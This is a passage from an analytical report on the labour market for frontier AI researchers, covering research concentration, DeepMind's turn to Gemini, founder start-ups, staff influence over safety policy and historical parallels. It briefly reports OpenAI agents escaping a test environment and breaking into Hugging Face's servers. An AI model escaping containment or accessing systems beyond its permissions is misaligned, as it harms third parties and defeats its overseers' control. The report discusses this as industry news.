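Company research was less varied than other research on every measure used. Companies concentrated on recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware for deep learning, and wrote relatively little about health, law or ethics. However, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon also had some of the narrowest ranges of topics for their size, close to Google and Microsoft, though these estimates are imprecise. Companies recruit heavily from such universities. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that a quarter of job moves by AI researchers at the five top-ranked institutions led to industry.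 A researcher who goes from Stanford to Google may therefore change the field's variety much less than the average gap between companies and universities suggests.

More recent studies find that computer science as a whole is still becoming more concentrated. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the topics of papers from before and after the arrival of language models and found that those in computer science had become more alike, while those in physics and mathematics had not. The study attributes this to computer scientists' established pattern of clustering in emerging areas, which are now deep learning and generative AI.

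The narrowing of research is clearer in computer science as a whole than within AI. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that AI grew from 40% of computer science publications in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025, while the shares of computer systems and theory fell. Of about 919,000 switches between areas of computer science, 54% were into AI, and mid-career researchers made most of those. The number of new ideas in AI grew with each wave of breakthroughs, while in other areas it fell below its pre-2012 level.

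High pay at frontier labs can explain only part of this. Researchers can switch to AI without changing employer, and many have good reasons to, since deep learning works well and attracts grants and students. Access to chips matters too. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that participation in leading AI conferences now depends strongly on specialised hardware.

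Published papers also reveal less and less about what companies are doing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. It suggests that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge.

### Google DeepMind's turn to Gemini

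Google DeepMind shows how a lab can change direction while it is still growing. It became known for open-ended science, including AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Nolan reports that it has since organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, but were then asked to build products for Google.

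DeepMind also began to publish more cautiously. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques or work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

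Google had restricted criticism of its own technology before. In December 2020 it dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, after a disagreement with senior managers over a paper on the risks of large language models.

The AlphaFold team has largely broken up. According to Zeki Data, 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind since it appeared in 2021, or about 11% a year, which is not unusually high for this market. More strikingly, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the remaining authors over the previous year. Some went to Gemini projects, but others moved to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

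According to Zeki's figures on specialties, DeepMind lost ground in computer vision as well as language models in the year to August 2026, but gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. By this measure, its staff became more varied while its managers were concentrating on Gemini.

One explanation is that competitors bid hardest for language-model specialists, so DeepMind had more trouble keeping them than roboticists. But Zeki sorts people by expertise, which may differ from their current work. For example, a protein specialist whom DeepMind moves to Gemini would presumably still count as a scientist in these data.

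### Hiring or products as the cause

The timing suggests that competition over products started DeepMind's change of direction. Staff say the change came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Financial Times reported the embargo in April 2025, two months before Meta began its recruitment drive, so Meta's offers can't have caused the change or the embargo. DeepMind reportedly imposed the embargo to stop competitors from benefiting from its research.

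Competition for staff should, if anything, push a lab to publish more. Jurowetzki and colleagues say one reason companies do basic research is that the freedom to publish attracts people who want academic recognition. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cite evidence that companies that allow publication can hire researchers for about 20% less than those that forbid it.

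A rough calculation shows why frontier labs restrict publication anyway. If a lab has 1,000 researchers who would each cost $1 million a year under a publication ban, allowing them to publish would save about $200 million a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $23 billion a year in early 2026. If it lost even 1% of that revenue to competitors by publishing its methods, the loss would exceed the saving.

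The limits on publication may in turn have affected who works at DeepMind. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring position worsened at about the time it tightened the rules. Hurd also sees more of its research-minded staff leaving to start their own companies, often with friends. If the limits are part of the reason, some of the departures resulted from the change of direction rather than causing it.

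Talent competition probably had more influence on the AlphaFold reassignments, which happened between mid-2025 and mid-2026, when bidding was intense. A lab losing language-model specialists to Anthropic and OpenAI has an obvious reason to move its other good researchers onto Gemini. But DeepMind might have moved them anyway to catch up with its rivals' products, and no public evidence shows how much each motive mattered.

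### Spending on individuals or institutions

Sanders and Schneier argue that companies that want faster scientific progress should build strong institutions instead of paying enormous sums to individuals. They point out that papers by larger teams have more impact on average, and that even Nobel laureates work in larger teams than they used to. Their examples include LIGO, the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves, and DeepMind's work on AlphaFold. An institution can also outlast the people who built it, and committees and peer review spread decisions about what to study among many people.

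They recommend that universities raise pay for students and junior researchers and limit the growth of professors' salaries. They cite Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, as an example to follow. Its developers released the weights, the data and the development process, and they aim to provide a trustworthy public tool rather than compete with frontier models.

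The evidence on teams is weaker than it looks. Large teams may have more impact because they have more money or because successful researchers attract collaborators. The evidence also doesn't show that a team's leader is easy to replace. Sanders and Schneier picked LIGO and AlphaFold as examples after both had succeeded, and many large institutions have achieved little. A frontier lab that already has a large, well-equipped team may gain a lot from one person who chooses its experiments better.

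The argument is stronger when applied to the variety of research. Sanders and Schneier mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. That annual sum would pay 1,250 postdoctoral researchers $50,000 each, not counting equipment and computing power. They might do less to improve Meta's next model than one star researcher would, but they could work on hundreds of different problems.

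DeepMind's recent history also weakens the case for relying on institutions to preserve a line of research, since even a strong institution will do so only as long as the people in charge want to continue it. The lab, which produced AlphaFold, had more staff than ever in 2026, but its managers had moved most of the AlphaFold team to other work.

### Famous researchers with their own companies

Researchers who disagree with their employer's direction can now raise money to follow their own. Three recent companies each raised about $1 billion in an early funding round:

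| Company | Founder and previous employer | Early funding | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | $1 billion, September 2024 | $30 billion, March 2025 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $3.5 billion, March 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion, 2026 | $5.1 billion, 2026 |

Investors were paying mainly for the founders. When Safe Superintelligence reached its $30 billion valuation, it had about 20 employees and no revenue.

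AMI Labs has the most clearly different technical aim. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after arguing that companies focused on language models will reach a dead end. AMI builds world models, which represent how the physical world behaves so that an AI system can remember, reason and plan. It plans to develop them with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics. Its first partner, Nabla, makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. In March 2026 the work was still at the research stage, and AMI doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years.

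*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for such alternatives. It claims that shared tools and benchmarks have drawn the field towards one kind of model, which narrows the search for better ones and slows progress. It also cites LeCun's argument that a language model's errors build up as its output gets longer. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and almost no chance of completing 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the model never corrects its errors, and reasoning models often can.

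Like AMI, the American start-up World Labs develops world models, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have worked on them for years. AMI therefore adds effort to a neglected approach more than it starts a new one.

Ineffable Intelligence presumably continues Silver's work on reinforcement learning. His AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. A general AI system that learned this way would be very different from a language model, which starts from text people have written. But frontier labs now also use reinforcement learning heavily, so Ineffable's approach may differ from theirs only in emphasis.

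Safe Superintelligence differs from other labs mainly in its business plan, which is to build a safe AI system that surpasses people and to avoid the pressure of product cycles until then. This frees its researchers from work on chatbots and coding tools, but outsiders can't tell from the plan which methods they use. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to a partnership that will increase the company's computing power about tenfold, and planned to invest $5 billion. That much computing power would suit either a large language model or something new.

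Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, so it is too young to judge by its results. All four came from Google, where Dean had worked for 27 years, and their backgrounds give little reason to expect methods that differ sharply from those Google and its competitors already use.

Some of this variety may be existing research that moved from one company to another. Silver worked on reinforcement learning at DeepMind for almost 13 years, and LeCun could pursue world models at Meta. If their old employers have cut back on this work, the new companies partly replace what the field would otherwise have lost. But the founders have far more control over money and staff than before, so they are more likely to test their ideas at a large scale.

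AMI and Ineffable together raised $2.13 billion, only about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Investors may be willing to fund several approaches, but most of the field's computing power still goes to one.

### Whether the new companies can last

Competition for staff helps famous researchers start companies, but it also raises salaries, which makes those companies harder to keep going. If AMI's $1.03 billion has to last five years, the company can spend about $206 million a year. Paying fifty researchers $1 million each would leave $156 million for computing power and everything else. If competitors' offers forced AMI to pay them $4 million each, only about $6 million would remain. Frontier labs can afford such pay far more easily, so rising salaries do the most harm to the small companies that add variety to research.

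Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in early 2025. When Sutskever refused, Meta hired the company's chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross. Sutskever took over as chief executive, and the company later secured Nvidia's support. It survived losing one of its three founders, though Gross was more an investor and manager than a researcher.

Thinking Machines Lab, led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, has lost many more people. By May 2026, 13 of its original team of 42 had left, including three of its six co-founders, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*. Meta hired at least seven of its staff, and OpenAI and xAI hired others. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave, said the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job, Axios reports.

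Several of the departures came just after employees had completed their first year at the company, when a year's worth of shares usually vests all at once. Suppose an employee has been promised $4 million in shares over four years. A competitor that hires this person after eleven months has to replace all $4 million, but a month later it has to replace only $3 million, because the employee already owns the other $1 million. If a start-up hires its whole first team at about the same time, they all become cheaper to hire away about a year later.

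Even so, Thinking Machines Lab has kept releasing models and, according to Realtid, has grown to more than 150 staff. The company survived losing almost a third of its original team in little more than a year, at least while it could raise money and attract replacements.

A company that loses its founders may find it harder to keep a distinctive approach than to survive, because many of the people who can replace them come from the same few labs that everyone else recruits from. For example, Soumith Chintala, the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, had helped create PyTorch at Meta, the software that much of the field uses to build its models.

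## Does scarcity give researchers influence over safety and company policy?

Few researchers can raise a billion dollars to follow their own ideas. Those who stay at a lab may still influence what it does, because a lab that can't easily replace people has good reason to keep them happy. They can ask for more money, but also for permission to publish, computing power for safety research, or a change in how the company deals with governments.

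### Trading pay for a say

Suppose losing a researcher would cost a lab $10 million, and the researcher threatens to leave unless the lab drops a plan worth $30 million. The lab is better off accepting the resignation. If four such researchers make the same threat, losing them all would cost $40 million, so the lab is better off dropping the plan. They also need somewhere else to go, or the lab may not believe them.

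A lab can let one researcher publish without changing anything for other staff, but a safer policy benefits everyone who wants it, including staff who risked nothing to get it. Each employee who wants the policy is therefore tempted to leave the complaining to others. Letters and petitions help because many people sign at once.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much pay scientists give up for permission to publish. Stern surveyed a small group of postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers, and compared the offers each person had received. Comparing different people would hide any trade-off, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Employers that let scientists publish offered about 20% less pay, and the result held when Stern left out university jobs.

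However, publishing improves biologists' chances of getting a better job later, so some may have accepted lower pay as an investment. Publishing also benefits the scientist personally, so the study is weak evidence of how much anyone would sacrifice for a safer company.

For AI researchers, the evidence comes mostly from interviews and job moves. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's staff praised its open debate and the freedom it gave researchers, and its commitment to safety seems to have attracted some of them. But Anthropic was also smaller than its rivals and growing quickly, and developers liked its models, so the ratios can't show how many people moved because of safety.

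### OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. The signers threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

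OpenAI's employees won more, and more quickly, than any other group of AI staff has. They had leverage because the company would have been worth very little without them and they had other jobs to go to. But they used this leverage to restore a chief executive, and many had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Several of the employees most worried about safety, including Jan Leike, apparently didn't sign the staff letter, although Leike did call on the board to resign.

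Leike's own group had much less success. He co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team was "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who left OpenAI within a few months in 2024. OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported.

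These departures didn't get the remaining staff more computing power. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 and said it was integrating the group across its research. Leike joined Anthropic, so at least part of the safety work OpenAI lost continued at a competitor.

One departure led OpenAI to change a policy. When the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), this put about $2 million of his shares at risk. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said former staff could keep their vested shares. The change probably had more to do with publicity than with scarcity, because Kokotajlo had already left.

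### The petition to slow AI development

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signers later passed 1,380. One of them, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

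Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within about a day. But endorsing it put them at little competitive disadvantage, because a slowdown enforced by governments would apply to their competitors too, and the petition didn't ask any lab to slow down alone. Senior executives also signed it, so it isn't clear that junior staff had to persuade anyone. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

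Both companies paused some training that summer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this partly to growing concern among staff, including the petition. The more immediate cause was a series of security incidents. In July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that the break-in prompted OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

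The pause was short and partial. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Any effect the petition had on the pace of AI development was small.

### OpenAI's shift on regulation

Staff seem to have had more influence on their companies' political positions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, after resisting regulation and opposing candidates who supported it, began working more closely with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois to make AI companies more transparent and, at the last moment, one in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring about the change. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

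OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, but its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly the technology is advancing. People close to the labs offered a third explanation, that voters had turned against AI and some regulation seemed inevitable, so companies wanted to influence the rules instead of fighting them. All three explanations could be true, and a company under political pressure would find it easier to give its researchers what they wanted.

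The evidence is more direct for a decision by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, and had pledged another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives details of the argument that took place on the company's internal Slack. Employees warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talent to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's summary, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026). At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes him as writing that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here".

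In this case, the employees named the competitor that might benefit, and the executive cited the effect on staff. Even so, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar credited progressive campaigners with the decision. The decision also left the first $25 million in place. In October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

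Anthropic has come under similar pressure. Curi reports that the company's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Later that year, critics attacked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the bill would have let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and would have removed much of states' power over AI companies. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, though it apparently still didn't intend to let states halt training. Wiblin thinks such campaigns work partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the villains, and he urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting.

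Some officials in Washington think the researchers have too much influence. A person close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had done research on model training for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, many at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

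Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that in February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, wrote on leaving that "the world is in peril." This time, unusually, senior colleagues still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

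Coxon's resignation drew wide attention, but Anthropic announced no policy change in response. Executives at both labs have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon has since said the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, researchers can influence what the labs say in public but not how fast those labs develop AI.

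### Dismissals, shares and replacements

Scarce skills don't guarantee job security. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team: Wang, a programme manager, and the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Both researchers had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it.

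The three researchers OpenAI fired gave different accounts of why. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and had later asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

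OpenAI says its dismissal of the three safety researchers had nothing to do with raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that there was a further breach of trust, which it doesn't describe. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case suggests that safety researchers have less leverage than people who train models, because losing safety researchers doesn't delay the next release. The three also warned that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak.

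Unvested shares discourage researchers from resigning in protest more than from moving to a rival lab. A rival often replaces the shares that a recruit forfeits, but a researcher who leaves for a nonprofit, or leaves the industry, usually loses them all. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money", and admitted that he liked having them. Once shares have vested and employees can sell them, the money may have the opposite effect, since someone with several million dollars can afford to resign.

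When worried researchers leave, less worried ones may take their places. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped by this possibility. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a reckless decision. If 20 of them resign and two of their 20 replacements would object, the lab is left with 12 objectors instead of 30.

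Growing wealth may change who joins a lab. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Stern's result suggests that if a lab offers $800,000 when its rivals offer $1 million, the people who accept are likely to value something else about it. If its shares later make the job worth $3 million, it will also attract people who don't care about its mission. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the shares became worthless, but candidates can guess which answer will help them get the job.

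All of this bargaining power would also shrink if AI systems learned to do the researchers' work.

### Whether to stay or leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to quit. He argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that each company has to win because its rivals would be worse. As an alternative, he offered his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. He repeated the appeal to CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, after Anthropic's listing had made many of its employees rich.

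Bengio concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main reason others give for staying. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against a wider campaign for companies and employees to stop work unilaterally. He thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he argues, the outcome will depend on whether the leading companies are full of people who take the danger seriously, so a campaign that persuades those people to quit makes things worse.

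In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replies that people shouldn't help build something that might kill everyone unless they have a very good reason, and that the possibility that someone else would replace them isn't one. He thinks resignations clearly help raise the alarm. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for a pause to fail, but doesn't think every individual has to.

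Much of the disagreement is about how likely the labs are to succeed without a pause. Alexander thinks a really good effort would have at least a 90% chance of succeeding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Someone at a lab has good reason to stay and improve the effort if they share Alexander's estimate, but little to gain by it if they share Habryka's.

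The effect of a resignation also depends on the kind of work the person did. Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable when Coxon left, but a lab that loses a safety researcher may develop its models just as quickly, with fewer precautions. Even a mass resignation might not slow the labs much directly. If the 8–10% of staff who signed the petition all quit, research output would fall by only 3–4%, assuming other labs depend on staff about as much as Anthropic seems to. The loss would shrink once the labs hired replacements, but it would be larger if the signers included many of the best researchers. Most people who resigned would have their main effect by influencing the public, governments and the colleagues they left behind.

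Coxon told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Such checks still need people inside the companies. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave it access and staff such as Korbak to work with.

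### The market for safety researchers

Researchers who want to work on safety outside the labs usually have to accept lower pay. The labs don't publish how many safety researchers they employ or what they pay them, so only general figures are available, such as Epoch AI's estimate of about $350,000 a year for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. Labs also offer large amounts of computing power and access to models that outsiders can't study.

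Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that the appeal of working at a frontier lab affects people long before they take a job there. Fellowships that train new safety researchers highly value mentors from these labs, and some people reportedly apply mainly because they expect a fast route into one. Junior researchers who hope to be hired then have a reason not to criticise the labs. The appeal extends to funders too, as the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety work, left to join Anthropic. Douglas relies on personal impressions and gives no headcounts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

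A safety researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic may achieve more there, with better models to study. Such moves do more harm to independent evaluation than to safety research as a whole, because a lab's employee can't replace an outsider who is free to publish an unfavourable result. If universities, nonprofits and government institutes can't afford experienced evaluators, they will find it harder to check the labs' claims about their own models.

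Higher pay at the labs also makes independent work more expensive. LawZero's $200 million would pay for about 570 researcher-years at $350,000 each, or 200 at $1 million, before any spending on computing power. But some of the labs' wealth goes to outside groups, and Douglas expects a wave of new funding for AI safety from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation. This would help outside groups compete for staff, although those that depend on such donors may hesitate to criticise the companies the money came from.

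## What happened when earlier industries competed for scarce experts?

Japanese cotton mills, Californian chip makers, biotechnology companies and developers of self-driving cars all depended on a few experts they couldn't quickly replace, and competed to hire them. The cotton, chip and biotechnology industries grew quickly. Self-driving car companies spent billions of dollars, and several of the highest bidders for experts gave up.

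### Japanese cotton spinning

When Japan opened to foreign trade in the 1860s, cheap imported yarn wiped out its traditional spinners. To compete, Japanese firms needed mechanised mills and people who could choose and run the machines. By 1892 the country had only 57 university graduates in mechanical engineering, and seven of them worked in cotton. In *Centers of Gravity*, Agarwal, Braguinsky and Ohyama (2018) followed 90 spinning firms from 1883 to 1914 to find out why a few came to dominate.

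Firms attracted engineers by offering training and authority as well as jobs. Mie Spinning recruited Tsunezo Saito in 1886, paid for him to study in England and made him a director in 1891. Hirano sent Kyozo Kikuchi to England, then shared him with two other mills, Settsu and Amagasaki, which also made him chief engineer. In 1893 Hirano's president refused to promote Kikuchi to top management because he was an engineer. Amagasaki promoted him despite similar objections from its shareholders. Kikuchi eventually left Hirano, which then had trouble keeping its other engineers. In 1902 Settsu bought Hirano's mills and put Kikuchi in charge of them.

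Seven firms gathered most of the trained engineers, and they also grew much faster than the rest:

| | Early 1890s | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven firms' share of university-trained engineers | About 45% | Over 75% |
| Seven firms' share of engineers from technical schools | About a third | Almost 70% |
| Their average output compared with other firms | 3.6 times | 9.1 times |

These firms grew partly by buying competitors, and Mie alone made nine acquisitions. Engineers may have joined these firms because the firms were already well run. Agarwal and colleagues mainly found that firms grew fastest when two or more leaders shared control without falling out. Such firms also added university-trained engineers faster, but the researchers don't claim that their statistics establish cause and effect.

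Owari Spinning shows how little a good engineer could do without support. In 1890 it was almost as large as Mie and had an equally well-trained chief engineer, Shunichi Hattori. After its other leaders left, the shareholders refused to appoint anyone to handle sales and management, and cut Hattori's pay by 20%. By 1904 Owari had only doubled its capacity, while Mie's had more than quintupled. Mie bought Owari the next year. More generally, *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability* (Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues, 2015) found that mills bought by larger firms were no less physically productive than the buyers' own. The acquired mills made less profit because they held too much stock and left more of their capacity idle.

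There is better evidence that engineers sped up the whole industry. *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth* (Braguinsky, 2015) traced the technical advice that each mill received. Many of the small mills that the government had promoted followed the advice of Masatatsu Ishikawa, an official with no engineering training. He favoured water power, which often failed in dry seasons, and chose machines that didn't suit Japanese cotton. The mills he advised produced about 25% less per spindle than other government-backed mills.

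Osaka Spinning, a private company, instead persuaded Takeo Yamanobe, who was studying insurance in London, to study engineering and work in a Lancashire mill. Osaka Spinning opened in 1883 with steam power and better machines, and by 1886 it made 46% of the industry's yarn. Other private firms copied it and hired their own engineers. In 1893, Indian and American cotton, which suited the machines better, made up more than twice as large a share of the cotton used by mills with college-educated engineers as of that used by other mills. The mills with these engineers were also more productive and more profitable.

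By 1898 the difference in productivity had disappeared. The trade association had spread the new methods, partly by sending every firm samples of yarn made from Indian cotton, and weaker firms had closed or sold out. A few engineers sped up the whole industry, largely because firms shared what they learned. New universities and technical schools greatly increased the supply of engineers, so the seven leading firms could take a growing share without reducing the number at other firms.

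The engineers also changed the industry's direction. Under Kikuchi, Amagasaki moved into fine yarn, which Japan had previously imported. By 1899 Japan made more of one such yarn than it imported, and Amagasaki produced 70% of that output. Two firms that tried to enter the same market without a university-trained engineer were out of business by 1903. Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues (2020), in *Product Innovation, Product Diversification, and Firm Growth*, also found that making products that had not previously been feasible was a key to firms' growth.

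### Semiconductors from 1957

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, opened a laboratory in California in 1956 to develop silicon devices. Few people knew how to make them, and Shockley was hard to work for. Eight of his leading employees left in 1957 to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Their backer, an aerial-camera company, agreed to lend them $1.38 million over 18 months in return for an option to buy the business for $3 million, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). The camera company used the option in 1959.

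Chip companies came to compete for staff by offering stock options. The most famous offer went to a manager, Lester Hogan, who ran Motorola's semiconductor business. Fairchild hired him in 1968, and seven colleagues came with him. Martin (2008), in *C. Lester Hogan, Physicist Who Fought Motorola, Dies at 88*, reports that people in the industry began to measure pay in "Hogans". Motorola's shares fell by 10% and Fairchild's rose by 19%. Motorola sued for damages and, as Time's *Management* reported, asked the court to stop Fairchild from hiring more Motorola staff.

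Motorola lost its lawsuit against Fairchild in 1973. The judge ruled that Fairchild's results had been too unimpressive for anyone to calculate damages, and Fairchild dismissed Hogan as president a year later. Investors had badly misjudged what Hogan's move would do for Fairchild, and they may also have misjudged Alphabet's loss of two researchers in June 2026.

Fairchild's most important advances came before most of its staff left. Jean Hoerni, one of the eight founders, devised the planar process, which made it possible to print transistors in large numbers instead of making them mostly by hand. Another founder, Robert Noyce, realised that the same method could put a complete circuit on one chip. Employees then left to use these ideas elsewhere, including Noyce and Gordon Moore, who founded Intel in 1968. By 1986 an industry chart traced 126 chip companies directly to Fairchild, according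 to the Computer History Museum.

Fairchild never fully recovered from these losses, but the field probably moved faster. Research that Braguinsky summarises found that employees often started companies because their employers wouldn't pursue promising ideas. Such departures add work that the old company would not have done. The departures from Fairchild also broadened research and development. Some of the new companies specialised in integrated circuits or manufacturing equipment, and Intel became a pioneer in memory chips and microprocessors.

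Knowledge also spread without anyone changing jobs. Bell Laboratories, where Shockley had worked on the transistor, licensed its inventions and told the licensees what it knew. One of its vice-presidents explained that the company couldn't make all the technical contributions itself. Frontier labs share far less, so researchers moving between them may matter more for spreading knowledge.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

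AnnaLee Saxenian made the best-known argument that job-hopping speeds up innovation. In *Inside-Out* (1996), she compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both grew out of military spending and university research, but their fortunes later diverged. The job figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*, and the rest from Saxenian.

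| | Silicon Valley | Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| High-technology jobs, 1970 | 60,000 | Over 90,000 |
| High-technology jobs, 1990 | 265,000 | 150,000 |
| Companies among the 100 fastest-growing in US electronics, 1990 | 39 | 4 |
| Venture capital received in the 1980s | $9 billion (northern California) | About $3 billion (Massachusetts) |

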